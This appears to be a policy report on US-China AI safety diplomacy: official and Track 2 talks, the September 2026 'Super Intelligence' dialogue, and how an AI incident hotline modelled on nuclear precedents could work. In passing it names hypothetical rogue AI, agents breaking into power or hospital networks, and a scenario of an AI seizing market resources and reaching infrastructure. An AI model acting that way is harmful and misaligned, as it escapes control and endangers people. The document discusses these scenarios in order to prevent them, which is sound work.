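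Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth, and constructive", but outsiders can learn very little from that description. In November the ministry used the same three adjectives for talks about farm products, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

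The ministry also called the New York talks the two countries' "first" dialogue on AI, although the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. On 24 September its spokesman, He Yadong, told reporters that the New York talks were the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese text, in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), adds that He Lifeng and Bessent held the talks as their countries' designated leads.

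Geneva was the first government dialogue on AI, and New York was the first held within the trade talks. The ministry was probably counting from when AI entered its own process. The new count also spared both governments from having to explain what had happened to the second round promised in 2024.

### What each government announced in Washington

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version followed on 26 September. The table compares their wording on AI. The White House lines are as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and by Berkowitz, and the Chinese wording is from *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

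| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Term for AI | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

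The two sides agreed on the substance but did not settle on a term for the technology. According to the White House, Xi agreed to say "super intelligence", and Trump later claimed that Xi liked the term. But the Chinese government still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later. The difference does little harm at present because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But a later administration could take the term literally. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital network would not count as an SI incident.

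One government's account put the next meeting "by November" and the other's put it "in November". Read strictly, the first means before the month begins, while the second allows until the 30th. Neither account specified a day or a place. Both called it the "next" meeting, so both governments evidently counted the New York meeting as a round of the new dialogue.

A dialogue on "risks and benefits" covers more than Bessent's concern in May about non-state actors. The Chinese side can bring up access to technology, as it did in Geneva when it protested against chip controls. The American side can reply that the controls are a security matter, and the two can spend a whole session on this without discussing testing.

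The presidents promised even less in their own remarks, which were compatible with a dialogue that had no agreed limits. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House that people must always keep AI under control.

### November: a speech, a summit and an unconfirmed round

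Bessent and He next spoke on 6 November, in a video call that Greer also joined. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. It does not mention AI, though the officials may have discussed it, since readouts are selective. The next AI round was due that month, but Beijing chose to publicise the trade dispute.

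Four days later, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected each side to share how it tests advanced models before release and how it keeps "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more specific than the September texts. Each side could present a document on its testing methods for the other side's experts to assess. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

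After an exchange of practices, each country could still ignore what it learned. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argued that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would be far harder for the American side to discuss, because Bessent had praised US companies for cooperating voluntarily and the US president opposed new rules.

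On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

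Trump went further the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In May he had thought guardrails hard to reconcile with competition, and in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the new guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. A guardrail restricts what somebody may do, which "communication and coordination" need not do. If Trump later believes that Xi has broken a promise about guardrails, Beijing can point to its own readout and deny having made one.

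Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

It is also unclear what happened to the November round. In September, Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then gave the date as 27 November, eight days after the summit. Its article, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), says both sides had confirmed the date but names no official who did so. It adds that the two teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics several times, in person and online.

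As of early December, there are no known reports that the meeting took place or that either side postponed it. A postponement seems more likely than a secret session, because both governments published readouts after Geneva, and China's commerce ministry announced the farm talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended. However, officials could have met at a lower level without announcing it. If officials did not meet at all, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves.

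The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, Florida. The State Department announced Xi's visit on 12 November, but Beijing had not confirmed it when Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* listed the expected guests. On 5 December, Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported that Trump had again said Xi would come. Neither report mentions talks on AI. The presidents will also have to consider the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

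### Who should run the talks, and where

The two known rounds differed in almost everything a government can choose, so they allow a comparison, though only a rough one because the presidents and the technology also changed.

In Geneva, the lead agencies were mismatched, with American security officials meeting Chinese diplomats. In New York, each side sent the official who handles the economic relationship. Bessent and He know each other from earlier trade rounds and can take a proposal to their presidents quickly. This is probably why their talks produced a named dialogue and an incident channel within a week, although the summit would have put pressure on any negotiators.

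But neither of them runs an organisation that tests AI models. In the United States, CAISI does that work. It is part of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, who, rather than Bessent, led the American AI discussions at a G20 ministers' meeting in early September. According to KJZZ, Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. If the dialogue is to exchange test methods, the Treasury will need experts who report to Lutnick, and China would have to bring back the agencies that played supporting roles in Geneva.

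A CAISI engineer can explain how to test whether a model resists misuse, but diplomats should decide how much of that test to show a rival government. The simplest arrangement would be for Bessent and He to approve a list of subjects and for technical staff to meet on their own between the high-level sessions. That would also ease the shortage of time, since specialists could spend two days on one test while the two officials discuss tariffs.

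Including AI in the trade talks has the practical advantage of using an established forum. The New York meeting was the eighth round of those consultations, so they already had staff and met regularly, and both countries want enough from them to keep attending. The Geneva talks had no such support when governments changed. The disadvantage is that AI safety now depends on trade relations. A dispute over chips can push testing off the agenda, and either side may be tempted to make concessions on one to gain on the other. If the trade truce lapses in January, the AI meetings could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

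Trade talks also leave out the armed forces. Neither He Lifeng nor Bessent commands them, so the two can't work out rules for drones or for AI in nuclear command. Those subjects need defence officials and a separate forum. An incident channel doesn't clearly belong in either forum, because an intrusion by an AI agent could be a commercial or a military matter.

The dialogue has also depended on meetings between the presidents, with every step so far either following one or preparing for one. Summits impose deadlines and give officials a reason to settle differences. But when the presidents lost interest after 2024, nothing else kept the dialogue going. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create at the same Beijing summit in May 2026, is an example of a more regular arrangement. It began operating in late September and held its inaugural meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture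 group met in Beijing ten days later.

Some of that difference is due to the subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China can buy more soybeans without revealing anything secret. A working group on AI would give specific people a reason to keep meeting when no summit is planned, though the hard questions would still be hard to resolve.

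### Do the talks achieve anything?

Sceptics can point to a thin record. The two governments held two known rounds of talks in three years, 28 months apart. Developers in both countries released several generations of models between the two rounds. The September outcome was largely a promise to exchange views, which officials had already done in Geneva. The American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, concluded that Trump's November trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

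They can also argue that the talks fail because both governments want to win, a problem that better organisation won't fix. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, at the same press conference where he announced the guardrails, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believes this will not slow its own companies because of a dialogue. It may even find the dialogue useful, since a president who can point to one faces less pressure to regulate at home.

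Defenders of the talks can answer that a dialogue was never supposed to restrain either side's development and takes only a few days of officials' time. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told the Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead. For some risks, those aims are compatible. Neither government gains if a criminal group uses a model to attack a port, or if a runaway agent is mistaken for an act of war. Both can work on these dangers without giving up any advantage, except perhaps by revealing their own weaknesses.

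The subject matter has also become more specific. In Geneva, officials discussed AI risks in general. By November 2026, Bessent was talking about methods for testing models before release, and the two sides had agreed in principle on an incident channel. This is progress in stated intentions, but there is no public evidence yet that either government has sent the other a test method or named the officials who would answer an alert.

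The sceptics have a much stronger case about the race, since three years of talks have not slowed either country and neither has offered to slow down. But this does not make the talks useless for dealing with accidents and criminal misuse, where the two countries' interests overlap and work has barely started. The next round will be informative even if it produces no agreement. If technical staff attend and the two sides exchange even one testing procedure, defenders of the talks will have their first real evidence. A third "candid" exchange of views with no follow-up would be little different from the Geneva meeting.

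## Unofficial talks and the concerns the two sides share

When the official talks lapsed after Geneva, private experts from the two countries kept meeting. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing jointly run one series of these meetings. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and held the 14th in February 2026.

### What private experts can do that officials can't

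In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, argues that unofficial suggestions are easier to disown. When a serving official suggests a limit on military AI, the other side may treat it as an offer or a sign of weakness. If a retired official suggests the same limit and it goes badly, the government can deny any involvement. Edelman compares the talks to the UN's expert groups on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments are free to ignore.

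Private experts also have more time. Serving officials, Edelman says, can't hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question.

Funding partly determines whether unofficial talks can survive a political quarrel. A two-decade series of talks on nuclear weapons stalled in 2019 after the Trump administration withdrew its funding, according to The Express Tribune. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have used private money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation and have met in neutral countries. A new US president can't cancel private funding, though Beijing could still tell its experts not to attend.

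### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The series began in October 2019 and deals with AI in national security. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, has led the American team in recent years. Participants described their methods in Brookings' public discussion *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

For the first few years the participants published nothing, which made it easier to speak freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought the memos were among the most useful things they did. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush out unsafe weapons and will have a reason to rush their own. A competent memo from the Chinese side weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, because an army may still ignore what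 the scholars know.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution added war games, some of which mixed Americans and Chinese on the same team. In one kind of scenario, an AI-enabled weapon makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players try to stop the fighting from escalating. Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so the players had no national position to defend. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each side feared most.

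The teams noticed early that they lacked common definitions, and in August 2024 they published a glossary. China Daily calls it "shared", while Brookings writes of "parallel glossaries", which suggests that some definitions still differ. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that understanding the differences was part of the purpose. For example, the teams tried to work out why each side understood "meaningful human control" as it did. If two governments promise human control but mean different things by it, each may later accuse the other of cheating.

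The 14th round, in Munich, brought together more than 40 people. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026), participants discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and how to keep non-state actors from misusing models. Three months later, Bessent named misuse by non-state actors as the main subject for official talks.

### What the scientists ask of states

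The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mostly from China and the West, and end with public statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The table compares the first three statements, drawing on the quotations in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) and on Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

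| Meeting | Request to states | Request to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Coordinate on safety, and fund outside safety and governance research in at least the same proportion as developers | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Cooperate internationally on "red lines" | Don't build systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators |
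| Venice, 2024 | Create an international body that could later set standards and check compliance, with penalties such as loss of market access | Show the national authorities that a system won't cross the red lines |

A government could grant most of the Oxford request on its own, since it mainly concerns money. The Beijing red lines are more demanding because a state can enforce them only if it knows what its companies' models can do. In Venice the scientists proposed that developers should have to prove this, and that countries could bar violators from their markets. Neither government came close to promising this in September 2026.

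A fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* says the meeting was about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and that the scientists again urged international cooperation.

The signatories are eminent, but they don't speak for governments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western scientists among them, work in Canada. Their agreement with Chinese colleagues is good evidence that experts in different countries take the same dangers seriously, but weak evidence of what the US government would accept.

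Other series cover AI alongside related subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and people from industry discussed AI and chips, and the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records their joint recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, co-organises talks on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. According to NTI (2026), the second round took place in 2025 and the organisers planned a third in Beijing for about October 2026. Tsinghua also talks to Europeans, and held four dialogues on AI and security with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025 (Tsinghua CISS, *Summary and Key Outcomes*, 2026).

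### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

People who attend such meetings have chosen to talk to the other side, so their agreement may not be typical. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied what governments and companies had written for domestic audiences. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, draft laws, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they covered. Two authors then separately judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

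| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing and simulated attacks; outside audits; registration or licensing; labelling AI content |
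| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot projects |

The two sides' concerns therefore overlap most on ordinary product quality, and only moderately on the dangers that led the presidents to discuss AI. For example, the two countries have approached chemical risks differently. A safety test by a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and checked whether a model would produce forbidden text. Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. Both countries could truthfully report that they test for chemical risks, but their results would not be comparable.

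The American documents also dealt far more with AI that escapes human control. That difference has probably narrowed, at least among specialists. In May 2026, Chinese scholars at several institutions named loss of control as a shared danger, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The American half of the sample is partly out of date. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that talks wouldn't necessarily be most valuable on the subjects where the two sides agree. They did not measure how consistently different researchers labelled the same passage. The study is best read as a list of subjects on which the two sides already have some common ground.

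They advise matching each subject to a forum. Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from criminals and terrorists, while standards bodies could take up the reliability of commercial products. Track 2 talks would cover newer ideas, such as registering models above a compute threshold or using AI to test other AI.

### What each topic would give away

A shared concern may still be unsafe to discuss. American critics worry that China will learn how to build better models from conversations about safety, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to be careful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes four questions about any joint project: whether it would make the most advanced AI more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the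 rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security; a partner builds in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Shared protocols and good practice | A state bends the standards to suit its own companies | Easier |
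| Shared computers and software | A partner tampers with them or uses them to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Methods for testing models | Testers reveal how to get the best performance out of a model, or what they know about weapons | Harder |

Protocols are a safer area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Cooperation on testing is riskier because a good test for a dangerous ability has to draw that ability out, and the methods for doing so can also improve a model's performance. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

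This is awkward for the official dialogue, since Bessent wants the two governments to share how they test models before release. Bucknall and colleagues suggest choosing safer parts of testing to work on, such as how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. But a government won't learn from that whether the other side's biological tests are any good. Agreeing on a definition of an "AI incident" looks like a better place to start, because it reveals almost nothing and any incident channel will need one.

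The ranking is the researchers' judgement, and they didn't weigh the benefits of each area against its risks. Cooperation can also be worthwhile even when a rival gains from it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them.

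### Did unofficial talks produce the nuclear statement?

Participants in the unofficial talks can most plausibly claim to have influenced the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. Kahl said that members of his dialogue had already agreed on this principle and were proud to see the presidents endorse it. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), China had never made such a statement before.

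The order of events fits Kahl's account, but it fits others too. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* notes that Chinese media had predicted a joint declaration on human oversight before an earlier November summit, apparently the one at Woodside in 2023, so the idea was probably circulating among senior officials a year before Lima. aisafetychina credits the official talks in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy each already favoured.

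An official's memory of taking the idea from the dialogue, or a memo from the experts to a ministry, would be much better evidence, but the participants mentioned neither when they told the story in January 2025. The official meeting in Geneva also counts against their account, because the unofficial talks had not helped the two governments agree on what the meeting was for. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" because the governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. His group had by then been meeting for more than four years, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that other experts were holding talks in Thailand at about the same time.

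The experts may still have made the Lima statement easier to reach by showing each side that the other's specialists could accept the principle, but this is unproven. Their influence on the incident channel is also uncertain. Xiao Qian, a senior member of the Tsinghua team, called for communication on AI incidents in May 2026, and the governments agreed to a channel in September. But a scholar at Fudan University made a similar proposal the same week, and nobody has shown whose advice, if anyone's, the officials took.

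Edelman answers sceptics that Track 2 talks should offer better ideas and can't claim better access. This is a fair description of their role, but those ideas can improve safety only if they reach officials.

### Who the Chinese participants speak for

Access is less of a problem on the Chinese side, where the usual complaint is that participants are too close to the state. In an earlier series of nuclear talks, the Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the army and the other with the Foreign Ministry, according to Pacific Forum (2024), the American institute involved. Americans in such talks may be giving their own opinions while their Chinese counterparts say what they have been instructed to say.

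If a Chinese delegation with ties to the army agrees to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, Beijing has probably allowed it, and what the Americans say is more likely to reach someone with power. But because of those ties, any agreement the delegates reach may show only what Beijing finds convenient.

The Chinese experts in the Brookings talks disagree with one another, at least about technology. At the public discussion, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as people in all areas, while Xiao said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. The Chinese experts were more guarded about the armed forces. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, only Schneider answered. She said that the United States had published its policies and that the group was still waiting for China to do the same.

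## Incident channels and hotlines

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a standing line for warning or questioning each other about serious AI events. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence. In November, Bessent called it a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, Sputnik reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the line, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

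### The path of a warning

Suppose an agent built by an American company breaks into a power company's network in China during a test. Before the US government can tell the Chinese government, the developer has to notice the break-in and report it, and US officials have to decide that it is serious enough to pass on. They then have to send a message that the Chinese side can trust. Someone in Beijing who understands the message has to read and answer it, and the two governments then have to establish what happened and whether the break-in is over.

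| Step | What the two governments have settled in public | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the company | Nothing | How closely developers must watch their agents |
| Report to its government | Nothing | Whether companies must report, and how fast |
| Judgement against a threshold | The channel is for "incidents" | What an incident is |
| Message | Either side can send a warning, which Bessent says should be prompt | Format, language and amount of detail |
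| Authentication | Nothing | How the receiver knows who sent the message |
| Receipt | Nothing | Which office answers, and whether it answers at night |
| Reply | Nothing | Whether the receiver must respond |
| Follow-up | A separate dialogue where officials can discuss risks | Whether anyone must investigate or share findings |

The agreement therefore covers little beyond the message itself. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, still called a hotline "a step in the right direction", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He was more worried that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, an argument reported by EconoTimes.

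In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) worries more about detection and reporting. Under nuclear arms control, the government that sends a notice also owns the missiles, so it knows what it is reporting. But private companies own the most advanced AI, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them.

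States can use a channel to ask questions as well as to give warnings. For example, if an American developer's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's systems and the power company notices first, Beijing can ask Washington whether an American system is responsible. Washington then has to find out whose agent it was, and may have to ask several companies.

The time available depends on the target. An agent that interferes with a nuclear command network could leave the US or Chinese government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the specialists from both countries in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US nuclear policy seems to allow nuclear use in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. A channel that has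 to wait for a company's report is too slow for such a case and is better suited to incidents that develop over hours or days.

### Which events qualify

Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware), which retells a Reuters report, adds that such incidents might include rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other side could mistake for an attack. The fact sheet published after the summit does not define such incidents.

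Experts have suggested narrower tests. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The most complete definition is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The paper defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

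The table applies each test to three hypothetical events in the United States or China. The results are approximate because Triolo and Chan were giving examples, not drafting a rule.

| Proposed test | An agent enters a government health portal but does no damage | An agent shuts down a hospital | Criminals steal a frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | No |
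| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes | Not until somebody uses the model |
| Danger requiring an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Probably | Yes, one of their own examples |
| Threat to national security (US proposal) | Unclear | Probably | Probably |

A test based on access gives earlier warning than one based on harm, but officials would have to deal with more alerts, many of them trivial. One solution is to use different thresholds for different levels of government. Technical staff could exchange notices about minor break-ins, while anything involving nuclear command would go straight to the leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommended in comments to VOA. Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers of use, based on an industry body's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

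They would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. That is reasonable once the responsible party is known, but in the first hours the victim may not know who that is. The incident channel has to accept questions about events that later turn out to be attacks, or governments won't be able to use it when they most need to.

A trigger limited to events "in either country" would also exclude incidents that start elsewhere. In 2024 Lawfare published a scenario in which China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China might want to call the United States even though neither country built the system or has yet been harmed.

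### How the older lines worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline was a teleprinter circuit, not a telephone, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated, so both had a written text and neither had to rely on a hurried interpreter.

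Encryption also served as authentication. Operators in Moscow and Washington encrypted each message with a reel of random characters that they used only once, and only the other government had the matching reel. If a message decoded into readable text, the receiver could be fairly sure who had sent it. The operators also exchanged test messages every hour, and each government promised to deliver real ones promptly to its leader. An AI channel will need a similar way to authenticate messages, because software can now imitate an official's voice. It should also run on separate equipment, since an AI incident might affect the ordinary network.

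On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the Moscow–Washington hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. The message was good because it concerned his own forces, he sent it while they were moving, and Soviet observers could compare it with what the aircraft then did. A message about an AI agent would also be more credible if it included something the other state could check, such as the time by which the developer will shut the agent down.

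The 1963 memorandum didn't specify what the leaders should tell each other. In 1971 the two governments specified some of this in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also had to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create the same risk. The state whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless.

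Two ideas from the 1971 agreement are useful for AI. It required each government to report suspicious events before anyone had explained them, and it combined this duty to warn with a duty to act. For a runaway AI agent, acting would mean having the developer stop it. Both duties were easier to meet in 1971 because the governments controlled the weapons themselves.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987, added permanent staff. Al-Sayed describes the centres as a secure line, open day and night, for notices that arms control agreements require. The notices are short and follow a fixed format. Most are routine, so each side gets regular practice. Elmgren and Koh explain that the American centre's director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a serving military officer.

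An AI notice could use the same approach. A form might record when the developer noticed the event, which networks the agent reached, whether it is still active, how to recognise its traffic and whom to call. To agree on the form, both governments would have to decide what they need to know, and Al-Sayed thinks this could lead to broader rules on AI.

The closest precedent is a set of cybersecurity measures that Obama and Putin announced in June 2013, which set up three channels between their governments. Engineers on the two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software. Duty officers at the nuclear risk reduction centres would relay questions about cyber incidents of national concern. A direct telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

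These measures could help with misunderstandings but not with deliberate hostility. The working group on cybersecurity stopped meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' line to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had interfered.

### Unanswered calls

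The record between the United States and China is worse. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries also have a telephone link, but China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. Soon after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call, but Beijing refused, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

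The defence link also has a practical fault, since each call needs 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh blame the other failures on politics rather than technology, because refusing a call is a way to show displeasure. Another likely reason is that Chinese officials don't want to speak before their leaders have settled on a position. A channel for AI incidents could partly avoid this by separating the acknowledgement of a message from the reply. A duty officer would confirm within minutes that the message had arrived and that a technician had understood it, without commenting on who was at fault. Beijing could still refuse to acknowledge a message, but it would have less excuse for doing so.

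A state can also receive a message and fail to pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attacking missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the crews. A warning about an AI agent, too, would have to reach whoever is defending the affected network.

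Some Chinese officials object to hotlines on principle, arguing that they encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it less dangerous. Defence Minister Li Shangfu made a related argument in Singapore in June 2023, saying that the way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

The objection has some force for surveillance flights, which the United States chooses to fly, but less for runaway agents, which neither government wants. Still, if Washington could excuse every break-in with a polite message, American companies would have less reason to prevent them. Al-Sayed makes a similar criticism from the American side, warning that a line between governments can hide failures for which the developer should be held responsible.

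One remedy, suggested by the 1971 agreement, is to require each side to stop the agent as well as report it. The Trump administration may not accept such a requirement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Elmgren and Koh accept this limit and propose a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments. Such a channel would be easier to agree on but would do less to answer the Chinese objection.

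Godek and Elmgren are more optimistic about keeping such arrangements going in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They would add regular meetings to define incidents, share information, set notification procedures and review events afterwards. Their model is the military maritime talks, in which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss encounters at sea. China suspended these talks in 2022 and later resumed them, according to the South China Morning Post, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted another working group in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May. The talks recovered from a political dispute but weren't available while it lasted, an interruption that is tolerable for review meetings but would be much worse for an emergency line.

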